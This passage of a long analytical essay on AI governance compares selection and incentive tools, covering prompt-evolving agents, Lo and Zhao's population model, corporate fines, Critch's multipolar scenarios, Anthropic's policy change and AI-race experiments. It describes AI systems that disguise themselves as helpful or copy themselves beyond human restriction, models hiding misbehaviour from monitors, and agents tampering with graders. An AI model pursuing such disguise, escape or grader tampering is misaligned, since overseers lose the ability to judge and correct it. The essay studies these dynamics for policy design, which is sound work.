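units a round, which is positive only if *q* is above 80%. At 37%, the average agent lost about 215 units a round. By the last round accuracy had reached 94%, and the average agent earned about 70. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, so even in the last round the average agent lost 60 units. That market bankrupted about two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the market that fined errors, and it was still selecting for shorter answers when the experiment ended.

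Every agent submitted an answer in every round, but the terse agents answered quickly and were usually wrong. Their prompts had come to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

The neutral version, which made removals at random, shows how much of this came from selection. Its token use rose from 310 to 383, probably because rewording a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, though the rise was not statistically significant. The market that fined errors reached a final accuracy of 94%, compared with 67% in the neutral version. After correcting for the researchers' twelve comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Token use in that market rose to 443, which is not clearly different from the neutral version's 383. The token market ended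 far below the neutral version in both accuracy and token use.

The charge also reduced variety. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. On average, 1.3 of the twenty founding lines survived, compared with 5.1 in the market that fined errors and 6.7 in the neutral version. If the researchers had then started fining errors, few lines would have been left to select from, and accurate agents would have had to arise again through rewording.

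### Traits that change together

In biology, correlated traits are characteristics that change together because of a shared mechanism. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, average token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each of the three conditions, so the link is a property of the language model rather than of either market. Token use accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy between agents (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

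Someone who knew about this link could have corrected for it by charging for tokens and fining errors at the same time. The average agent at the end of one market wrote 443 tokens and was right 94% of the time. At the end of the other, it wrote 160 tokens and was right 10% of the time. The longer answer costs 283 units more and makes an error 84 percentage points less likely, so accurate agents do better only if the fine for an error is above

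283 / 0.84 ≈ 337 units.

With a fine of 200, the combined market would still have favoured the terse agents. To change which agents the market favours, the fine has to be larger than the saving from neglecting the trait.

The experiment was easy to design this way because researchers already knew that written reasoning helps models with arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings after a pilot run, and did not let the agents trade or communicate. Their results show that this kind of collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen among products that customers check. They suggest it is more likely where customers cannot or do not check the work. Most commercial AI systems do have a cost per token.

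Nobody has measured most of the links between traits that matter to safety. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two that others have found. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, and models optimised for human approval became flattering at the expense of accuracy. A safety test could have similar side effects. For example, buyers who prefer agents that report few incidents might favour agents that are safe, or agents that are bad at noticing incidents.

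*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* argues that when a criterion fails to capture its purpose, AI systems that search more effectively for improvements may simply reach the rewarded behaviour sooner. Benchmark scores would keep rising anyway, so the paper recommends that people assess real outcomes independently and look at which behaviours the benchmarks encourage.

Employers have a similar problem when a worker divides effort between several tasks and they can measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better. A law that fined AI companies only for the harms that are easiest to count could draw their safety staff away from preventing the others.

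### Four ways to respond to a penalty

A test for safe AI can look for the right thing and still sometimes get it wrong. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this case mathematically, treating lines of AI systems as populations that grow at different rates. The model defines AI systems by their behavior, not their motives. An aligned system spends some of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed system spends everything on copying itself.

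People judge each system and restrict the copying of those they judge self-directed, by refusing to deploy them or by withholding computing power. The penalty *P* is the share of its copies that a restricted system loses. People misjudge aligned and self-directed systems at the same rate, *ε*, so they restrict some aligned systems and pass some self-directed ones. There are four types of system, and each passes its behaviour on to its copies.

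| Type | What it does | Growth, as a share of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts everything into copying and does nothing to hide it | 1 − (1 − *ε*)*P* |
| Compliant | Spends a share *c* of its resources on helping people | (1 − *c*)(1 − *εP*) |
| Display | Does not help people, but spends a share *d* on looking as if it does | 1 − *d* |
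| Escape | Spends a share *h* on copying itself where people cannot restrict it | 1 − *h* |

Display and escape systems avoid the penalty entirely, without needing to plan anything. If some variants happen to look better to the judges than they are, they lose fewer copies and become more common.

Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which AI systems have behaved somewhat like this. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The first case concerns training and the second concerns a single evaluation, so neither shows disguised systems spreading through a population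 over many generations.

### Why a harsher penalty can fail

For compliant systems to outgrow openly self-directed ones, the penalty has to be large enough that

(1 − *c*)(1 − *εP*) > 1 − (1 − *ε*)*P*.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *P* gives the lower limit:

*P* > *c* / (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*).

Compliant systems must also outgrow the ones that avoid the penalty. Let *k* be the smaller of *d* and *h*, the cost of the cheaper way out. Then

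(1 − *c*)(1 − *εP*) > 1 − *k*,

which gives an upper limit:

*P* < (*k* − *c*) / (*ε*(1 − *c*)).

In Lo and Zhao's worked example, helping people takes 10% of a system's resources, looking helpful takes 15% and escaping takes 20%. The judges are wrong 10% of the time. Compliant systems then grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 (0.1/0.81) and 0.56 (0.05/0.09). The table shows what happens at three penalties.

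| Growth of each type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Fastest-growing type | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 greatly reduces the openly self-directed systems, as the regulator intended. But the judges also mistake one in ten compliant systems for self-directed ones, and those systems now lose 90% of their copies. Compliant systems therefore lose 9% on average from mistakes, on top of the 10% they give up to help people. They now do worse than systems that give up 15% for a disguise that always works.

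The next two cases follow from Lo and Zhao's formulas, though Lo and Zhao do not compute them. If the judges are wrong only 5% of the time, the lower limit falls to 0.11 and the upper limit rises to 1.11. No system can lose more than all of its copies, so the upper limit no longer has any practical effect. At the maximum penalty, compliant systems grow only slightly faster than display systems (0.855 versus 0.850), and this advantage disappears if the error rate goes above about 5.6%.

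Suppose the judges are again wrong 10% of the time, but looking helpful reduces growth by 11% instead of 15%. The upper limit on the penalty falls to 0.11, below the lower limit of 0.12, so no penalty makes compliant systems grow fastest. A small penalty favours open self-direction and a larger one favours disguise. Halving the judges' error rate would make penalties between 0.11 and 0.22 work. But if looking helpful reduced growth by less than 10%, it would slow growth less than helping does, and neither better judges nor a different penalty could make compliant systems grow fastest.

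Lo and Zhao use one error rate for both kinds of mistake. If the two rates are separated, the upper limit on the penalty depends only on how often the judges condemn compliant systems. Suppose they condemn 2% of compliant systems and miss 30% of openly self-directed ones. With the original costs, any penalty above 0.15 works. If they instead condemn 30% of compliant systems and miss only 2% of self-directed ones, the penalty has to be between 0.14 and 0.19. A regulator who plans to punish harshly should therefore worry more about false alarms than about misses, as long as the systems that slip through do limited harm. This doesn't apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe, because the formulas include how fast systems grow but not how much damage each one does.

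The limits show which type eventually wins, but not how soon. At a penalty of 0.3, compliant systems gain on display systems by about 2.7% a generation. If there is one compliant system for every nine display systems, reversing that ratio takes about 165 generations. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as one generation, which lasts three months to a year, so the change would take at least 41 years. The same reversal against openly self-directed systems takes only 25 generations. A well-chosen penalty would therefore remove openly self-directed systems fairly soon but leave the disguised display systems in place for decades.

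Making it harder for systems to disguise themselves may be more promising than making the penalty harsher. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors, one version rewards a system both for real capability and for its success in manipulating evaluators. The two evolve independently, so selection for capability doesn't reduce manipulation. Harris suggests that replacing human judgement with objective criteria could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators. But systems could still score well without doing what the criteria are supposed to measure, as the token market's agents did.

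### What happens when the controls end

Controls may end because governments lift them, or because AI systems become able to copy themselves without anyone's approval. Lo and Zhao find that whether compliance would last depends entirely on whether people keep treating helpful systems better than others.

Suppose people treat all systems alike once the controls end. Helping still reduces how much helpful systems spread, so they lose ground to self-directed ones in every cycle. If it reduces their spread by 5% per cycle and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value in one generation. If 99% of systems were helpful when the controls ended, 88% would be helpful after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three. For the first 25 or 30 years, people could easily believe that the controls had worked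 permanently.

Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which people kept favouring helpful systems to some extent, but not enough to maintain the share the controls had produced. With 50 cycles per human generation, the average share of helpful activity stayed at or above 87% throughout the first generation. The long-run shares were between 20% and 48%, and the populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to them.

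If disguised systems spread fastest while the controls were in place, the population would have little real helpfulness to lose. It would look aligned until the penalties ended, and then its self-directed behaviour would become visible, although no system had changed its aims.

Controls that eliminated every fully self-directed system would have a longer-lasting effect than controls that eliminated only some. The population would eventually consist of the least helpful type that remained, and could become less helpful only if new variants appeared. Developers produce new variants all the time, so this protection may not last.

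The more dependable option is to keep rewarding helpful systems. Let *s* be the probability that people reward a helpful system, and 1 − *s* the probability that they reward a self-directed one. If the reward raises a system's growth by a share *B*, full helpfulness wins when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

If people judge correctly 90% of the time and the reward is worth 20% of growth, the left side is 0.16. The condition then holds if helping reduces growth by 10%, but not if it reduces growth by 20%. The condition closely resembles the biologists' rule *rb* > *c* for helping relatives, with the accuracy of people's judgements replacing kinship. Hendrycks argued that kinship gives AIs almost no reason to help people, but in this model targeted rewards can give them one.

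Lo and Zhao also describe a weaker protection that needs no rewards in normal times. All copies of a model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so a fault, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can affect them all at once. If people are more likely to restore systems that have been useful to them, helping people acts as insurance. A line of systems then grows fastest by splitting its activity between helping people and copying itself. The share spent helping is at most the probability of such a failure divided by the cost of helping. With a 2% chance of failure per cycle and a cost of 10%, that limit is 20%.

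That 20% is based on the assumptions that people never make mistakes and that AI systems cannot repair themselves. Once AI systems can provide about a fifth as much repair for themselves as people provide, the helpful share falls to zero, no matter how well people judge. It can also fall to zero without any new technology if the number of AI systems grows until each receives too little human help. If all copies of a line act together instead of independently, the line cannot split its activity, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none.

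AI systems may also be somewhat helpful but not helpful enough to prevent human decline. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of assumptions, without rewards and with systems unable to repair themselves, and found enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of them. With rewards worth 20% of growth, the figure rose to 36%. They warn against treating these figures as forecasts, because nobody has reliable estimates for the assumptions. The model also makes human population growth depend directly on what AI systems do, which is a drastic simplification, and largely leaves out the companies that decide which systems to train. The result about erosion requires only that helping people puts a system at a disadvantage and that people have stopped rewarding it.

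### Who pays for the checking

Treating helpful systems better than others requires finding out which ones are helpful, and that costs money. Suppose ten large buyers could each spend $1 million a year checking agents. Each buyer's checks push developers towards better agents, which is worth $300,000 a year to each of the ten. The checks one buyer pays for therefore produce $3 million in benefits, but that buyer receives only $300,000. A buyer that considers only its own costs and benefits will not check and will hope that the others do.

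Lo and Zhao obtain this result in an evolutionary model with two kinds of people. Some take on the burden of judging AI systems carefully, while others reward systems at random. If everyone benefits equally from the improved systems, the careful judges always do worse than the rest and eventually disappear. As they disappear, helpful systems lose their advantage and disappear too.

If careful judges keep part of the benefit for themselves, the outcome can depend on how many there are at the start. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 5% of cycles, helping carries a 10% penalty, careful judges are always right, and AI systems cannot repair themselves. Selection then favours helpfulness only if more than 49% of people judge carefully. If 80% do, it favours systems that spend 38% of their activity on helping. Each additional careful judge makes careful judging more worthwhile for the others, so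 a society can end up with almost everyone judging carefully or almost nobody.

In the model, people inherit their habit of checking from their parents, a process that would take centuries to matter. Organisations can change much faster, since a company can abolish its testing team in one round of budget cuts. The usual remedy for free-riding is to make everyone contribute, for example through a levy on AI companies or buyers that pays for a public testing body. A deployment filter would then depend on a rule that forces decision-makers to pay for it.

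Testers also need to be able to work without the systems they test. In another part of the model, people can either bear the cost of keeping up skills that do not depend on AI, or avoid it by relying on AI and lose out if the AI fails. The share who stay independent settles at the probability of a serious failure within a human generation divided by the cost of independence. If the probability is 10% and the cost is 30%, a third stay independent. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 0.5, a third of it could impose only 0.17. That is too weak if compliance costs 0.2, even when the judges make no mistakes. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people keep the skills they would need to control it.

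### Heavy fines and unreliable courts

The same arithmetic works for fines on companies. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year if it skips safety tests, which cost $10 million. Courts fine companies they find careless, but they miss 10% of careless companies and wrongly fine 10% of careful ones. A careless company can spend $15 million to hide its conduct, for instance by keeping damaging results out of its records, and never be fined. If the fine is *F*, in millions of dollars, an openly careless company earns 100 − 0.9*F* on average, a careful one earns 90 − 0.1*F*, and a careless company that hides its conduct earns 85.

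Testing earns a company more than open carelessness if the fine, *F*, is above $12.5 million, and more than concealment if *F* is below $50 million. At a fine of $80 million, a careful company earns $82 million and a company that hides its carelessness earns $85 million. Managers who compare these figures will stop testing and start hiding. Even if managers don't compare them, the companies that hide will have more money to grow. These numbers differ from Lo and Zhao's because a fine here is a fixed sum, not a share of growth.

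The lower limit exists because wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken the incentive to obey the rules. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that wrongful acquittals reduce the expected penalty for breaking the rules, while wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for obeying them. In the example, only 80% of the fine counts as a reason to test, so a $12.5 million fine is just enough to match the $10 million cost of the tests.

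Gary Becker made the standard argument for very large fines in 1968. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government can catch half as many people, double the fine and deter just as much crime for less money. This argument assumes that offenders do nothing to avoid being caught. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) drops that assumption and finds that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best, because offenders spend resources on escaping it. Langlais extends Malik's analysis and finds that the highest fine is still best if offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how severely. But even then, a tougher policy can lead to fewer arrests and sometimes to more crime.

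Penalties can increase concealment even when they also do some good. After Ohio passed a tough drink-driving law in the early 1980s, alcohol-related accidents fell by 20%, but hit-and-runs by drunk drivers rose by 8%, according to Time's *Drunk Driving Leaving the Scene*. John Umbeck, one of the economists who did the study, said that the higher the penalty, "the more there is to gain by leaving the scene". The two percentages are of different totals, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The study covered only 18 months, and other changes during that time may have affected the results.

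Price-fixing offers a parallel. In a theoretical model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), higher fines lead companies to spend more on hiding their agreements, and those that succeed may overcharge customers by more. This happens only when the authorities also run a leniency programme, which reduces fines for companies that confess.

Unreliable courts may lead companies to take too much care instead of hiding things. Polinsky and Shavell note that excessive precautions are common where the law punishes only fault, because extra care makes a wrongful finding of fault less likely. An AI developer might respond to an unpredictable court by running more tests than are worthwhile. Whether it does this or hides its results depends on which costs less, so a government that wants more care has to make concealment expensive.

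One way is to punish concealment separately. If courts in the example uncovered half of all concealments and fined the companies a further $20 million each time, hiding would cost $25 million on average instead of $15 million. The upper limit on the main fine would rise from $50 million to $150 million. Another way is to make the timing of checks unpredictable. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the highest possible fine is best when inspectors come unannounced but may not be when they announce their visits. For AI systems, a surprise inspection would check what an agent does in ordinary use, at a time neither its developer nor the agent can predict.

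A third possibility is to make it worthwhile for companies to report their own failures. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies companies whose employees break the law against the company's wishes. Strict liability can discourage such a company from investigating, because the evidence it finds may lead to its own punishment. Suppose the fine is $40 million and the authorities have a one in four chance of discovering the offence on their own. Staying silent costs the company $10 million on average, while reporting costs the full $40 million. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate".

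Arlen and Kraakman recommend very high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor their staff and report offences. Even a company that did both would owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it bears the full social cost of its business. In the example, reporting is worthwhile only if a company that stays silent and is caught pays more than four times as much as one that reports. If a company that reports pays $40 million, one that is caught after staying silent must pay more than $160 million, which a small AI company may be unable to do.

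Arlen and Kraakman wrote about people, but a developer is in a similar position when its AI agent causes harm the developer did not intend. The developer holds the logs that would show what happened, and if the law always imposes the full fine, it has a reason not to look at them too closely.

### Which problems the toolkits share

An incomplete measure causes trouble whether it decides which agents get copied or how much a company pays. A fine on companies, like the charge for tokens, can reduce something valuable that nobody thought to measure. A heavy penalty imposed by an unreliable judge can also reward AI systems and managers for disguising their behavior. Both approaches need somebody to pay for accurate judgements that benefit everyone.

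Selection tools add a difficulty because systems can be selected without knowing the rule. A manager who has to cut computing costs usually knows that customers still want correct answers, and may refuse a cut that would ruin the product. The agents in the token market did not know this, so nothing within the market opposed the collapse in accuracy. Selection can also make an unsafe system look safe without anyone deciding to deceive, so an investigator who reads a company's emails may find nothing, and the people who chose the surviving variant may believe it is safe.

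Ending a filter also has different effects from repealing a fine. When a government repeals a fine, managers can abandon their tests within weeks because they know how to run a company without them. After a filter ends, harmful AI variants return only as fast as somebody produces them and they outgrow the others. Removing every harmful variant can therefore delay the return of harm in a way that a repealed fine cannot. Because the change is slow, people can easily mistake a population that is still changing for one that has become safe.

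Incentives let a government encourage companies to report faults by promising them a lower penalty. Selection alone does not allow this, because a promise can't influence a line of AI agents that never learns how people choose between its variants. Regulators who filter AI systems can still make the offer to the developers, who are in the best position to notice that a system passed its test by mistake.

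## Who keeps the rules in place when competitors do not

A regulator's promise of a lower penalty is useful only if the regulator will still keep it next year. Both approaches depend on people and organisations continuing to apply them, such as an official who refuses export licences, a court that collects damages or a company that follows its own safety policy. They face competition too. A country that tests AI agents strictly may lose business to one that doesn't, and a company that pauses may lose customers to one that carries on. Some people conclude that policy has to change incentives first, and others that it has to change the conditions of competition first.

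### Inspectors have incentives too

The people who run gates and filters have their own interests. Suppose that among the ten developers, the inspector's test costs each of the five careless companies $20 million a year in lost sales and spares ten million customers $15 of harm each. The test is worth having, because customers gain $150 million and the companies lose $100 million. But few customers will campaign over $15, while a company that stands to lose $20 million can justify spending $5 million on lobbyists. After a few years, that lobbying may leave the inspector with a smaller budget and an easier test.

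Governments do change their minds this way. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China in 2023 and relaxed some of them in 2026. Buyers, too, would rather have someone else pay to check agents.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) uses a helpful distinction from the economist Masahiko Aoki between two meanings of "institution". An institution can be the rules of a game, such as a statute, or a stable outcome of the game, a pattern that lasts because the people involved keep finding it worth their while. A testing law is an institution in the first sense as soon as parliament passes it. It becomes one in the second sense only if inspectors do better by inspecting than by looking away, and companies do better by submitting than by moving abroad. On this argument, before requiring tests, a government should settle who pays the inspectors, what they lose by approving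 a dangerous system, and who can sue them for it.

### Critch's robust processes

The opposite argument is that an actor cannot stay both careful and important while its rivals gain by being careless. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a version of this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course no matter who carries out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different times. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member not to come.

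He then tells a story about what he calls the Production Web. Software learns to manage companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies do harm. Eventually they use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

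In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch attributes the ending, which is the same each time, to competitive pressure to produce. He compares this pressure to a control loop that keeps pushing towards faster production, whichever company or country yields to it first. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would therefore not be enough. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that such outcomes depend more on the structure of a market, including monopolies, regulation and regulatory capture, than on what particular firms do.

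In the restaurant example, the straggler comes back because he wants dinner. Nobody multiplies or disappears, so there is no selection. A process can thus be robust through incentives alone, selection alone (if companies that don't automate go bankrupt), or both. Critch's remedies are mixed too. He wants to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, which he calls a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. He also wants every AI system to have strong preferences against harming humanity, and thinks both kinds of intervention are "arguably necessary".

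### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected in the comments that competition explains how much companies produce but not what happens to the proceeds. If a company's AI managers serve its shareholders, the company will still automate, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. It will then pay its shareholders, who can spend the money on staying alive. For the story to end in extinction, the managers must have come to value production for its own sake. Christiano sees that as a failure to align individual systems, which their builders could fix.

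Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when in practice it comes in degrees. Small shortfalls add up. If each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of serving the shareholders, the chance that all of them do is practically zero. But a business can survive many bad decisions, so small shortfalls matter most when the errors all go in the same direction or when one of them is irreversible.

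Christiano also doubted that holding back is much of a disadvantage. In his example, most people in a fast-growing economy invest 99% of their income, one family invests 95%, and wealth grows in proportion to investment. By the time everyone else is 10,000 times richer, the family is about 6,900 times richer. Its share of the economy has fallen by less than a third, and it can afford whatever it needs. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through wars and insecure property, which would make treaties the thing to work on.

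The example depends on the sacrifice being small. A family that invested half as much as everyone else would be only 100 times richer, and its share of the economy would have fallen by 99%. Safety also differs from consumption, because a family can live well on a small share of a rich economy, but a careful developer with a small market share does little to prevent a catastrophe caused by others.

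### A pledge to pause

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

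Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

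The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under its own plans, the company will:

- publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks;
- keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments;
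- seek outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, and get at least one such review once its models can greatly speed up AI research;
- maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

It also makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's own plans nearly match its advice to the industry on lesser dangers but fall well short of it on greater ones. It expects to continuously meet the industry standard for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of weapon. The standard for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one is a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For these models, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, thorough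 logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but says it cannot guarantee safety on its own. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all frontier developers.

Critics agreed that the old promise was gone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* presented the change as the loss of a core commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company had basically given up hard commitments and now relied on arguments it found reasonable. He credited it for saying so openly, since breaking a promise in public is better than breaking it quietly just before a release.

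Whether one company's pause makes the world less safe depends on how rivals react. Suppose that a careful company's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and a careless rival's carries 4%. If the careful company stops and the rival carries on as before, the combined risk falls from about 5% to 4%. The pause increases the combined risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than one percentage point, perhaps because the rival hires the careful company's staff or loses the benefit of its safety research. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. A pause can also be temporary and put a company at little disadvantage. OpenAI paused its training after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face without first reaching an agreement with its competitors.

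Anthropic's change supports Critch's point that a persuaded actor may not stay persuaded. But its managers rewrote the policy because they expected to lose their position to a less careful rival, before that had happened. In the terms used for the ten developers, the prospect of between-actor change caused a within-actor change, so a credible promise that rivals would face the same rule might have been enough to preserve the pledge.

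### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in this position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units.

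Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. Players who lost the race faced no such risk. The researchers did not report the payoffs for whole races, but they follow from the rules. In the 60% version, a player who sticks to one choice in a race of average length can expect to earn:

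| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

The risk of losing everything is enough to make Safe the better choice against a safe rival, but not against an unsafe one. The same penalty can therefore be the right size for a careful industry and too small for a careless one, even if nothing else about the game changes.

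Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions: that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was equally common at 60% and 90%. It was somewhat more common in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, although one of the paper's figure captions gives the opposite result.

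In the researchers' main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The link held in every version of this analysis that included the rival's move. It was weaker in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, where it just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057) and the player's own last move was the stronger predictor.

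The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a player from a 50% chance to 57%. That estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.11) when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe them as exploratory. They also warn that the figures are only associations, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

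No player in this experiment went bankrupt or was copied, so all the carelessness came from people responding to one another. A rival's conduct seems to have made more difference than raising the private penalty from 60% to 90%, which favours rules that bind both sides over rules that act on only one. Real companies also have reputations and regulators to consider, and they compete for longer than the experiment's nine rounds.

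### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly let AI systems carry out their work, so it matters whether AI players would respond in the same way. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the race and had seven language models play it, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
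|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but humans responded mainly to the rival's last move, while no single feature of the race explained much of GPT-5.4-nano's behavior. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the private risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players did not respond to the penalty in this way. They also varied far more than the copies of any one model did.

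In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. Without any instructions about personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told to be a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in about 85% of its decisions, whatever its position. In the models tested, changing the described personality from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

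These results suggest that it matters who takes part, since replacing one model with another changed the outcome more than any feature of the race did. But the experiment did not let successful models replace unsuccessful ones. If companies copied whichever model won most often, the cautious models might disappear in the low-risk version, where always choosing Unsafe is the best strategy, and the differences between models would then matter only at the start.

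It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how the race would stand after a move only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better.

### Agents that refuse to trade with the selfish

Without a reliable outside authority, competitors might keep the rules in place themselves by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks them. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether this can last. In its model, AI farmers grow either hops or barley and must trade with each other to make beer. Each farmer then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in new farms. New farms inherit the rules of the farm that founded them, so farmers that give more to people spread their rules more slowly. Each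 farmer can read a partner's rules before agreeing to trade.

Suppose some farmers are enforcers, who give half their beer to people and trade only with other enforcers, and the rest are selfish, invest everything and trade with anyone. If *p* is the share of enforcers, an enforcer finds a willing partner with probability *p* and invests half of what they make, so enforcers grow in proportion to 0.5*p*. Selfish farmers can trade only with each other and grow in proportion to 1 − *p*. Enforcers therefore gain ground only if

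0.5*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that they must make up more than two-thirds of the population. A few selfish newcomers die out. But if chance or repeated mutation ever takes the selfish share past one-third, the enforcers collapse, and they would need to win back two-thirds of the population to recover.

Chassang works out how much of the time a population of *N* farmers spends in the enforcers' hands over the very long run, when mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. If enforcers give away a share *s* of their beer, the answer is

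(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)).

With ten farmers who give away half, the figure is about 0.2%. If they give away only 4%, which is close to the sacrifice in Christiano's example, it is 41%. With a hundred farmers giving away 4%, it falls to about 2%. A rule survives much better when it requires a small sacrifice than a large one, but over a long enough time even a small sacrifice can undermine it in a large population.

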